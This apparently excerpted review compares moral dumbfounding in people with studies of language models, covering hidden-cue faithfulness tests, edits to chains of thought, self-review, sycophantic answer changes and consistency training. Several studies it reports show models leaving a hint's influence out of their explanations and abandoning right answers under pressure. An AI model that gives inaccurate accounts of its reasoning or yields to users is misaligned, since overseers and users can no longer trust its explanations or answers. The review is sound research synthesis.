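In 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues reported that people can also hold moral views they are unable to defend, which they called moral dumbfounding. Their interviews with 31 students included the story, later used by Paxton and colleagues, of a brother and sister who have sex. The siblings use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and never repeat it. When students objected that someone would be hurt or that a child might have genetic defects, the interviewer pointed out that the story's details ruled this out. The share who approved rose only from 20% to 32%, and many of the rest eventually admitted that they couldn't explain why it was wrong.

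Haidt took this as evidence that moral judgments come from intuition and that reasons come afterwards. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a web page on moral psychology, quotes a later result from Haidt and Bjorklund that bears more directly on whether reasons cause judgments. Giving people another task to do at the same time made them more dumbfounded but didn't change their judgments. If the judgments had depended on the reasons people could no longer give, we would expect some of the judgments to change too. But people may still have had those reasons and found them harder to put into words during the extra task.

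In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) argue that the students had reasons all along and that the interview suppressed those reasons. In their first study, 24 students rated how believable it was that the sex would not damage the siblings' relationship. The average rating was 25 out of 100.

They then repeated Haidt's interview with 28 students. Of the 21 who disapproved, none changed their minds, and 15 endorsed the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, which looks like dumbfounding. But all 21 also said they couldn't believe the siblings' actions would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressured to drop the point about harm, or thought they were supposed to assume there was none.

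To get a stricter count, Royzman and colleagues gave 53 students several surveys over a semester. Only 14 believed that nobody was harmed and also agreed that breaking a moral norm is acceptable when it harms nobody. Four of those 14 had still condemned the siblings, and the researchers interviewed them.

- One explained that he had only been reporting society's norm.
- One changed her verdict on the siblings.
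- One kept her verdict and gave up the principle that harmless acts are acceptable.
- One saw the inconsistency and kept both his verdict and the principle.

Royzman and colleagues count only the last student as dumbfounded, or 1 in 53. Including students who never condemned the siblings lowers that rate, but one case is still very few among the roughly 36 who did.

This is a good reply to the claim that people condemn the siblings for no reason, but it doesn't show that their reasons produced the condemnation. Royzman and colleagues acknowledge that many students may have inferred harm because they already thought the act was wrong. The interviews mostly measured whether people had reasons, not whether those reasons caused their judgments. The two women who revised something are better evidence that reasoning can change a view, though they are only two people.

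### Hidden cues in a model's prompt

The usual test of faithfulness in language models works like the stocking experiment. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question, then give it the same question with an irrelevant cue that points to a particular answer. For example, a model might answer B to a history question. When the prompt also includes a note marking C as correct, the model might answer C and give historical reasons for it. If its explanation never mentions the note, it has left out a cause of the answer.

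Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early test of this kind in 2023, before developers had released reasoning models. In their test, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), cues pointing to wrong answers reduced accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and the models wrote detailed justifications for those answers.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues found that even reasoning models disclosed their reliance on a hint at rates often below 20%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites this result alongside other work in which reasoning models were more faithful than ordinary ones but still far from reliable.

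More recent results at first look very different from earlier ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) tests twelve reasoning models with six kinds of hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) takes 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced a model's answer and sorts them by whether the model mentioned the hint in its chain of thought, its answer to the user, or both.

| | Mentioned in the answer | Not mentioned in the answer |
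|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the chain of thought | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Not mentioned in the chain of thought | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The models mentioned the hint somewhere in their chains in about 88% of cases, whereas Chen and colleagues often found rates below 20%. The studies used different models, but they also measured different things. The newer figures come from keyword searches, which would count "the note points to C, but I'll work it out myself" as a mention even though it denies the hint's influence. *Lie to Me* warns that its keyword-based rates are only a rough indication. The 88% is better read as the share of cases in which the model wrote something about the hint, which doesn't require recognizing that the hint had changed its answer.

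*Lie to Me* describes the gap between chain and answer as awareness that the models systematically suppress, which may be too strong. An answer to a user is usually a short summary of the chain, and a model could leave out the hint simply because it leaves out most of the chain. Still, anyone who reads only the answer would miss the hint about two-thirds of the time, much as the interviewers would have learned nothing about position from what the shoppers said about the stockings.

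Chance is a problem for these tests, as it was for the detergent experiment. A model's answers vary from run to run, so some switches to the hinted answer are random, and the model has no influence from the hint to disclose. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) deals with this by running each question ten times with the cue and ten times without it, and keeping only questions where the cue raised the rate of the suggested answer by more than 20 percentage points. A question would still pass about one time in eight if the model had a 50% chance of giving the suggested answer both with and without the cue.

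### Cutting and editing the reasoning

A hidden-cue test shows what a model left out of its stated reasons. To test whether the reasons it gave affected its answer, researchers can alter them. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut the model's written reasoning short and made it answer immediately, or removed individual steps. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the missing text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* describes a complementary method of inserting an error and checking whether the model uses it in later steps. For example, a researcher could change "600 minus 200 leaves 400" to "leaves 300" and check which number the model uses afterwards.

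An answer that stays the same despite an error in the chain of thought is hard to interpret. The chain may not have affected the answer, or the model may have corrected the error without writing the correction down. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes such cases, which are frequent in multi-step mathematics, where a model can reach a memorized answer despite a faulty step. Either way, the written steps don't fully describe how the model reached its answer.

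A changed answer is easier to interpret because the researcher altered only the text. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted thoughts into models' reasoning, such as one about avoiding Lincoln. These thoughts reliably changed what the models produced, although DeepSeek-R1 sometimes did not follow them. When asked to explain their output, the models almost never cited the blatantly inappropriate thoughts. They cited plausible ones more often, but most models still did so at modest rates.

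This resembles choice blindness, except that the inserted thought helped produce the output, whereas the swapped photograph arrived too late to affect the person's choice. The models still left the thought out of their explanations. The experiment therefore provides evidence both that reasoning text affects what a model does and that the model's later account of its reasons is unreliable.

### How reasoning can carry an influence without naming it

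*Thought Branches* (2025) shows that a chain of thought can influence a model's answer without mentioning the cue. The researchers took chains in which a model had followed a hint without mentioning it, and moved the opening part of each chain to a prompt with the same question but no hint. They then had the model finish the reasoning many times. Since the hint is gone, any increase in how often the model gives the hinted answer must come from the transplanted text.

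The hinted answer did become more common, usually gradually, as the researchers transplanted more of the chain. No single sentence was responsible. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning". A model makes many choices as it reasons, such as which fact to recall, whether to present it favorably, and whether to double-check, and the hint slightly biases each one. For instance, models wrote "Wait", which often comes before they reconsider, 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

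In the disease problem, a model whose reasoning has been nudged might read about lives saved and write that the sure program guarantees 200 survivors, that the gamble will probably save nobody, and that officials should avoid catastrophic outcomes. These statements are true or at least reasonable, and they may well be why the model picks the sure program. But if it had read about deaths, it might have written that the sure program condemns 400 people. The wording would then have affected the choice by influencing the reasons that caused it. Query theory, which Wall and colleagues tested, gives a similar account of people.

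If so, checking a chain line by line won't reveal the bias, because every line can be defensible. *Thought Branches* reports that a model without the hint doesn't immediately reject the transplanted reasoning. The bias lies in which considerations the chain includes and omits, and seeing it requires comparing chains written with and without the cue.

The gradual increase also suggests that the models hadn't settled on an answer at the start for these factual questions, as Lee and colleagues propose they do for moral dilemmas. But some biases don't depend on a chain of reasoning. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how three Claude models and a Qwen model evaluate sources with reasoning on and off. In both modes, how a source presented its methods affected the models' trust, but whether its numbers made sense did not. The researchers conclude that this weakness exists before reasoning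 begins and that reasoning doesn't correct it, although turning reasoning on did change the size of some effects. When a bias is already present in answers given without reasoning, a chain may omit it because the reasoning never addressed it.

### Holding people and models to the same standard

People and models both give explanations that omit real causes but can still sound convincing. It would be inconsistent to treat this as proof that a model's reasoning is fake but as a quirk of introspection in people. The failure rates can't be compared, though, because the tasks differ. A person may miss a swapped card, a shopper may deny that an item's position affected their choice, and a model may leave a stray note out of its explanation.

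Another difference is that Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers explained a choice they had already made, whereas a model writes its chain of thought before it answers. It is fairer to compare the shoppers with a model that has to explain an answer afterwards, as in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, and to compare a chain of thought with a person thinking aloud while she decides.

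None of these studies shows that reasoning never changes a judgment. The order in which people argue for two options can change which one they choose. The evidence for models is in one respect more direct, because researchers can edit one sentence of a model's reasoning and rerun everything after it, which they can't do with a person's thoughts. This comparison doesn't support the view that people's reasons affect their judgments while models' reasons are only words.

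Hidden-cue tests are also limited as evidence about correction, because they examine explanations of the original answer. The student with two conflicting answers to the disease problem can see without introspection that the wording made a difference, just as Nisbett and Wilson learned about the position effect by counting choices. The important question is then whether recognizing this caused her to revise, which these tests don't measure.

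Models may have an advantage over people in obtaining such evidence. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models that have seen biasing information about a user can't accurately simulate the decision they would have made without it. They could learn what that decision was when the researchers let them send the question, with the information removed, to a fresh copy of themselves. A person who has read "400 people will die" can't use this method to find out how she would have decided without reading it.

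### What a matched experiment would need

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) comes close to a direct comparison, with choice-blindness experiments on people and fifteen language models. Each model chose between two responses, and the researchers then calmly thanked it for preferring the other one. In separate conditions, they described its choice correctly, with or without pressure to reconsider. This helps distinguish failing to notice a swap from giving in to a user. But the model's original choice stayed in the conversation, so the model could in effect look it up, while a person has to remember theirs. The researchers also removed the reasoning models' chains of thought, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning helps a model catch the swap.

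A matched experiment on framing could give people and models the same problems, each in two wordings, with a control group that gets the same wording twice. People would think aloud or write down their thoughts before choosing, and models would produce a chain of thought. Afterwards, both would answer the same question about what had influenced them. Raters would score the explanations without knowing which came from people, separating those that only mentioned the wording from those that said it had affected the choice.

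Researchers could also try a version of the transplant with people, giving the thoughts one person wrote after reading about lives saved to someone who has read a neutral version listing both survivors and deaths. If the second person becomes more likely to choose the sure program, the thoughts carry some of the wording's influence. For a fair comparison, models would also have to receive the thoughts as somebody else's, since people may be more critical of a stranger's reasons than a model is of text in its own chain. An editor would also need to remove words like "saved" from the thoughts, because those words would convey the original frame directly.

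The last step would test why people and models revise their answers when shown that those answers conflict. The control suggested earlier for moral judgments, pairs of cases that differ in something important, would work here too. If people or models make their answers to those pairs match as readily as they do for pairs that differ only in wording, then "the wording shouldn't matter" isn't what changed their answers, even if all of them write it down as their reason.

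## Experiments in which models review their answers or are trained to be consistent

No published study seems to have taken that last step of showing a language model its answers to both wordings of a question and asking which one it stands by. *Think Again!* (2025) comes closest. Its prompt gives a model its earlier answer to a question of opinion, such as whether governments should raise taxes on high earners, and asks it to confirm or change the answer and explain why. But the prompt includes only one answer, so it can't reveal a conflict between answers. DeFrame, the method for reducing stereotyped answers, makes a model consider the opposite wording, but its instructions already present the wording as the problem.

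The available evidence is indirect. In self-review experiments, researchers ask a model to check its answer and change it if necessary. They mostly use questions with a right answer, so they can tell whether a change was an improvement. In consistency training, they train the model so that an irrelevant cue in the prompt affects its answers less.

### Early tests of self-review

The first reports that models could improve their own answers were promising, but Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, attributed much of the improvement to how the experiments were designed. They had models answer a question, criticize the answer and then answer again. Some earlier studies had used the answer key to stop this process as soon as the model was right, so a review could correct a wrong answer but never change a right answer to a wrong one. The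 table gives the percentage of right answers with and without this use of the answer key.

| Model and questions | First answer | Review with the answer key | One review, no key | Two reviews, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, arithmetic | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

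GPT-4 answered only 200 questions of each kind, so its smaller changes could easily be due to chance. GPT-3.5's drop on the common-sense questions is much too large for that. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that test often look relevant, and that asking the model to review its answer may lead it to pick a different one.

Huang and colleagues also controlled for the number of responses. Three copies of a model that debated each arithmetic problem for two rounds, producing nine responses in all, got 83.0% of the problems right, while a majority vote among nine independent answers got 88.2%. The third control was for the instructions. For a writing task with constraints, the review prompt in an earlier study contained a fuller explanation of the task than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller explanation in the original prompt, the first attempt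 scored 81.8 and reviewing it lowered the score to 75.1.

### When yielding looks like correction

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. When asked to review its answers, it reverses half of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. This corrects 20 errors but introduces 30, leaving 50 right answers. Reversing answers by coin toss would give the same result on average, but a researcher who counted only the corrections would credit the model with fixing half of its mistakes.

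Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a formula for the net effect. If a is the share of answers that are right at first, c the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, and k the share of right answers that it abandons, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5, or −0.1. A review helps only when a is below c/(c + k), which is one half here. So if the same model had started with 40 right answers, its coin-toss reversals would have raised the total to 50, and the review would have looked like a success.

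A model can also lose accuracy even if it is more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (*Are You Sure?*, 2023) challenged ten models' answers to seven kinds of question in 67,640 short conversations. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell by 6 points because most of its first answers were right.

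The wording of the challenge mattered a great deal. Models changed 27% of their answers after "Are you sure?" and 57% after "I don't think so, are you sure?", though neither phrase contains any information about the question. A model that gives up an answer because of the second phrase is responding to an irrelevant feature of the prompt, the kind of influence that reflective correction is supposed to undo. Laban and colleagues cite research in which students usually gained marks by changing their exam answers, but those students could choose which answers to reconsider, while the models were challenged on every answer.

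The disease problem has no right answers to count, so researchers need a different control, namely answers that the wording did not distort. They could ask a model many questions in both wordings, in separate conversations, and sort the questions by whether its two answers agree. Then they could challenge every answer with the same neutral sentence. If the model revises answers that agreed as often as answers that conflicted, it is yielding to the challenge.

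If a model revises the conflicting answers more often, it may still not have recognized the effect of the wording. Wording probably has most influence where a model is unsure, and an unsure model changes its answers more easily. Laban and colleagues found that every model they tested changed wrong answers more often than right ones, which they took as a sign of uncertainty. In Lee's experiments, when a right answer that a model later abandoned was paired with one that it kept, the model's initial confidence was lower for the abandoned answer about 72% to 80% of the time. The comparison should therefore be between answers that the model gave with about equal confidence.

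Challenging a model's answers under both framings can also leave them inconsistent. A model that chose the sure program under "saved" and the gamble under "die" might switch to the gamble under "saved" and the sure program under "die", so the wording would still determine its choice. To resolve the conflict, the model has to change only one answer, which is hard to do on purpose without seeing both.

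### Newer models and longer replies

Self-review looks better in some of the 2026 experiments. Lee tested four small open models on multiple-choice questions, challenging each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When replies were limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones, and its accuracy changed by no more than chance could explain. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. Lee concludes that tight limits on reply length mainly hide a model's ability to correct itself.

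But Lee took each first answer directly from the model's probabilities for the four letters, before the model had written any reasoning. The long reply was therefore its first chance to work through the question. The improvement could come entirely from that reasoning, in which case the model would have done equally well if asked to think before answering. Lee's experiments don't include Huang and colleagues' control for the amount of work, which would settle this.

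Even with long replies, the challenge itself also led Qwen3-4B to abandon 11% of the right answers that it had given with at least 90% confidence. OLMo-2 7B began 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only 20% of its right answers on those questions. Such a concession is therefore poor evidence that a model has revised its answer. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) adds that researchers can reverse the result of a comparison if they count switching to another answer together with only giving up the first one.

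In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open models review their answers without any challenge or new information. Accuracy fell in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test. The largest gain in one set of results came from Llama-3.1-8B, which corrected 381 arithmetic errors but changed 44 right answers to wrong ones, 19% of those it had originally got right. Only 17% of its original answers were right, which is low enough to suggest a problem with the first prompt, as in Huang and colleagues' writing task.

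Zhang also gave eleven models five instructions for reviewing the same yes-or-no answers. All five lowered accuracy on average. A neutral instruction lowered it the least, and more forceful requests to switch added more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

A model that keeps its answer after being asked to review it may not have examined it. In one of Zhang's tests, OLMo-3-7B had to reply KEEP or CHANGE for each of its arithmetic answers, and it didn't change any of them. It wrote KEEP 869 times, and the scoring rule filled in KEEP by default in another 432 cases. Only 533 of its answers were right, so at least 336 of the answers it explicitly approved were wrong.

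*Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested whether recent commercial models change their answers to questions about images when given a false claim. The researchers replayed each model's first response either with a false claim about the answer or with no claim, then subtracted the changes that occurred without one. After this adjustment, false claims overturned between 6% and 73% of answers, depending on the model. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most resistant to false claims, but it also accepted the fewest valid corrections. Grok 4.6 was about as resistant and accepted many more valid corrections. A low rate of changed answers therefore doesn't show whether a model weighs objections or just rarely changes its answers.

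Asking current systems only "Are you sure?" still changes some of their answers. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the question changed 4% to 11% of answers, while false claims changed 15% to 34%.

### Errors in a model's own text

Asking a model to review its answer signals that something may be wrong. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models correct errors without being asked. In one condition, the user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model replies. In the other, the researcher puts the same error, "The answer is 3", into the model's own reply, as if the model had written it, and lets the model continue.

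Tsui defines the blind spot as the proportional drop in a model's accuracy when a mistake is in its own reply rather than in the user's message. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user made the mistake, but 20% of the time when the mistake is in its own reply, has a blind spot of 75%. The average across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models often had the knowledge to fix a mistake but continued as if it were right.

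The result is easy to overstate because the models hadn't made these mistakes themselves. When Tsui took errors that models had made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. The two conditions also differ in more than whose mistake it is. A model has to respond to a user's message, and a correction is a natural response, but after "The answer is 3" its reply is already complete and it would naturally stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these factors.

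Adding the word "Wait" after the planted mistake reduced the blind spot by 89%, with no further training. Qwen3-14B's average accuracy rose from 12% to 87%, about the same as with its reasoning mode on. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot even without the added word. Tsui attributes the difference largely to training data, since words such as "wait" or "hmm" are rare in ordinary training conversations but common in reasoning data. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%.

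This is good evidence that models have some counterpart to checking a first answer. But the benchmark consists only of mistakes, so its scores don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. The rates Lee and Zhang report suggest this would happen fairly often.

Finding an error is also a different task from fixing it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separately measures whether a model can detect, locate and correct an error. It reports that weaker models corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger model, possibly because the stronger model's remaining errors were harder. Framing effects are mostly hard to detect, because neither answer looks wrong on its own. A self-review that shows the model only one answer may therefore underestimate how well it could correct itself if it saw both.

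### Telling a model to avoid bias

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported an early positive result on moral questions in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023). They tested models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters, using some questions from BBQ, the stereotype benchmark that Lim and colleagues also used. With no special instruction, larger models relied more on stereotypes. The researchers then added the sentence "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes". When they also had the model first write about how to avoid bias, the largest model's bias score fell by 84%. The ability to follow such instructions appeared at about 22 billion parameters.

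Ganguli and colleagues call this moral self-correction, but the instruction comes before the answer, so the model never reviews or rejects an earlier answer. The experiment is closer to warning a person about framing before she reads the disease problem. It does show that the models had learned something usable about bias from their training, because the researchers didn't define bias or tell the models how they would be scored.

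Two of the other results cast doubt on whether the models were rejecting bias of their own accord. In one test, models filled in a missing pronoun in sentences about people's occupations. Under one instruction, their choices were unrelated to the share of women in each job, and under another they matched that share almost perfectly, so the models could follow either request. In another test, models judged whether to admit a student to a law school class, and only the student's race varied. The largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than a white one. After the instruction and the written reasoning, it was 7 points more likely to admit the Black student.

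The instruction seems to have made the model over-correct. The largest model treated the two groups equally only after a certain amount of training to follow people's preferences, and with further training it favored Black students. If the instruction had led the model to treat the groups equally, further training should not have changed that. Similarly, a model told not to be swayed by the word "saved" could start avoiding the sure program.

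Later researchers disagreed about which models can correct themselves and how well. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes the threshold of 22 billion parameters. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) tests models' behavior, analyzes their internal states, and concludes that when models correct themselves, they aren't sensitive to what is morally at stake and can't use outside feedback effectively. "Innate" is a strange standard, since everything a language model can do comes from training. The finding about feedback matters more here, because a model that couldn't use feedback would gain little from seeing its own conflicting answers.

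### Training models to correct themselves

Developers can also train a model to review its answers well. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) on pairs of attempts at the same problem. On a set of mathematics problems, the share of wrong answers that the model fixed on its second attempt rose from 9.5% to 14.5%, while changes from right answers to wrong ones fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. After training, the second attempt was 4.4 percentage points more accurate than the first. The model mostly learned to leave right answers alone, which a model that yields to every challenge cannot do.

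Unlike this kind of reward, consistency training doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it is a more natural candidate for correcting framing effects. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-3.5 reason through questions. They then added an irrelevant cue to each question, such as the user saying which answer they believe is correct, and trained the model to produce the same reasoning as before. They trained it on this one type of cue and tested it on eight others. For most of them, the table shows how many percentage points the cue added to the rate of the wrong answer it favored. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

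| Influence | Before training | Control | After consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (the trained cue) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| "Are you sure?" after a right answer | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Earlier example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black square beside a wrong option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
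| Average of the eight untrained influences | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The control model had the same amount of further training on its own answers, but without the cue. It achieved about a third of the average improvement, and the rest shows that training on one bias can help with others. The improvement varied greatly between biases. The training did not reduce the bias from the order of the options, which is the bias on the list most similar to framing. Chua and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompt contains no separate biasing text for the model to learn to ignore.

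Framing also makes it hard to find a clean prompt to supply the training target. Researchers can delete "I think the answer is B" from a prompt, but they can't simply delete "saved" from the disease problem, because the prompt has to describe the outcomes somehow. They could use a version that lists both survivors and deaths for every program. If they instead took the answer to one wording as the target for both, they would be training first-frame anchoring into the model.

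Consistency training also doesn't teach a model to notice a bias. The target reasoning comes from a prompt without the cue and never mentions the cue, so the model learns to write as if it weren't there. A later method, rate matching, rewards a model for giving the cued answer about equally often with and without the cue, so it doesn't specify what the reasoning must look like. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) tests this method in a similar way, training on one bias and evaluating on six.

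In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off. They compared training on the model's words with training on its internal activity, which teaches the model to process a prompt containing a cue as it would the same prompt without the cue. Both methods made models less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion, without making them less accurate on ordinary questions.

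These tests used cues that pointed to wrong answers. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) also tested correct cues in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They applied four kinds of consistency training to two small models and found that correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The training worked mainly when the cue came before the answer options, as it had during training. When the cue came at the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of its effect. The models had apparently learned to give less weight to cues placed before the answer options, whether or not they were correct.

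This lack of selectivity would do little harm when two versions of a story mean the same thing, since the word "saved" is never a good reason to prefer a program. But wording often carries information, and a model that has learned to treat every version of a story alike would ignore it. The control pairs suggested earlier, which differ in something important, would help detect this problem.

Consistency training also assumes that the clean answer is a good one. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Africa and Mani in which the training made already sycophantic models (those prone to agreeing with the user) more sycophantic.

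### Whether a correction lasts

One could argue that people and models still differ in a basic way. A student who sees her two answers can remember the lesson months later. An ordinary conversation with a chatbot doesn't change the model's weights, so a correction made in one conversation has no effect on the next.

That is true of a model used in this way, but it is weak evidence about how well the model grasps what is better or worse. A person who can't form new memories might realize every morning that the two wordings of the disease problem describe the same outcomes, and forget it by evening. It would be odd to say that she understands the two programs less well than someone who took notes. Remembering the lesson doesn't guarantee unbiased judgment either, judging by the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study.

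Some chatbots can also store notes and add them to later conversations, which could make a correction last. A note might read "describing outcomes as deaths instead of survivors shouldn't change my choice". It would work much like Ganguli and colleagues' instruction, which also comes before the answer, so it could help but also cause over-correction. It could also have no effect. When Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change an answer without a reason, the model abandoned 7.3% of its right answers, compared with 7.9% without the instruction. Those replies were short, and a larger model might follow such a note better.

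The effects of training carry over to every new conversation, but later training may undo them. Gupta and colleagues gave their models a further round of ordinary training on harmless instructions. On one of the two models, the four methods lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement. But the same training also made the original model follow cues more. After subtracting that increase, the researchers could not distinguish any of the losses on that model from zero. The corrections held up fairly well, though the test was short and the estimates are imprecise.

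Developers usually decide which corrections to train, and these experiments don't require the model to endorse them. Researchers could instead show a model its answers to two wordings of the same problem, ask which answer it stands by, and train it on its choices across many problems. They would train a second copy on answers picked at random from the same pairs. Both copies would probably become more consistent on those problems. The researchers could then test whether the model's own choices had added anything by giving both copies unfamiliar problems in new conversations, with only one wording in each, and comparing how much the wording still affected their answers.
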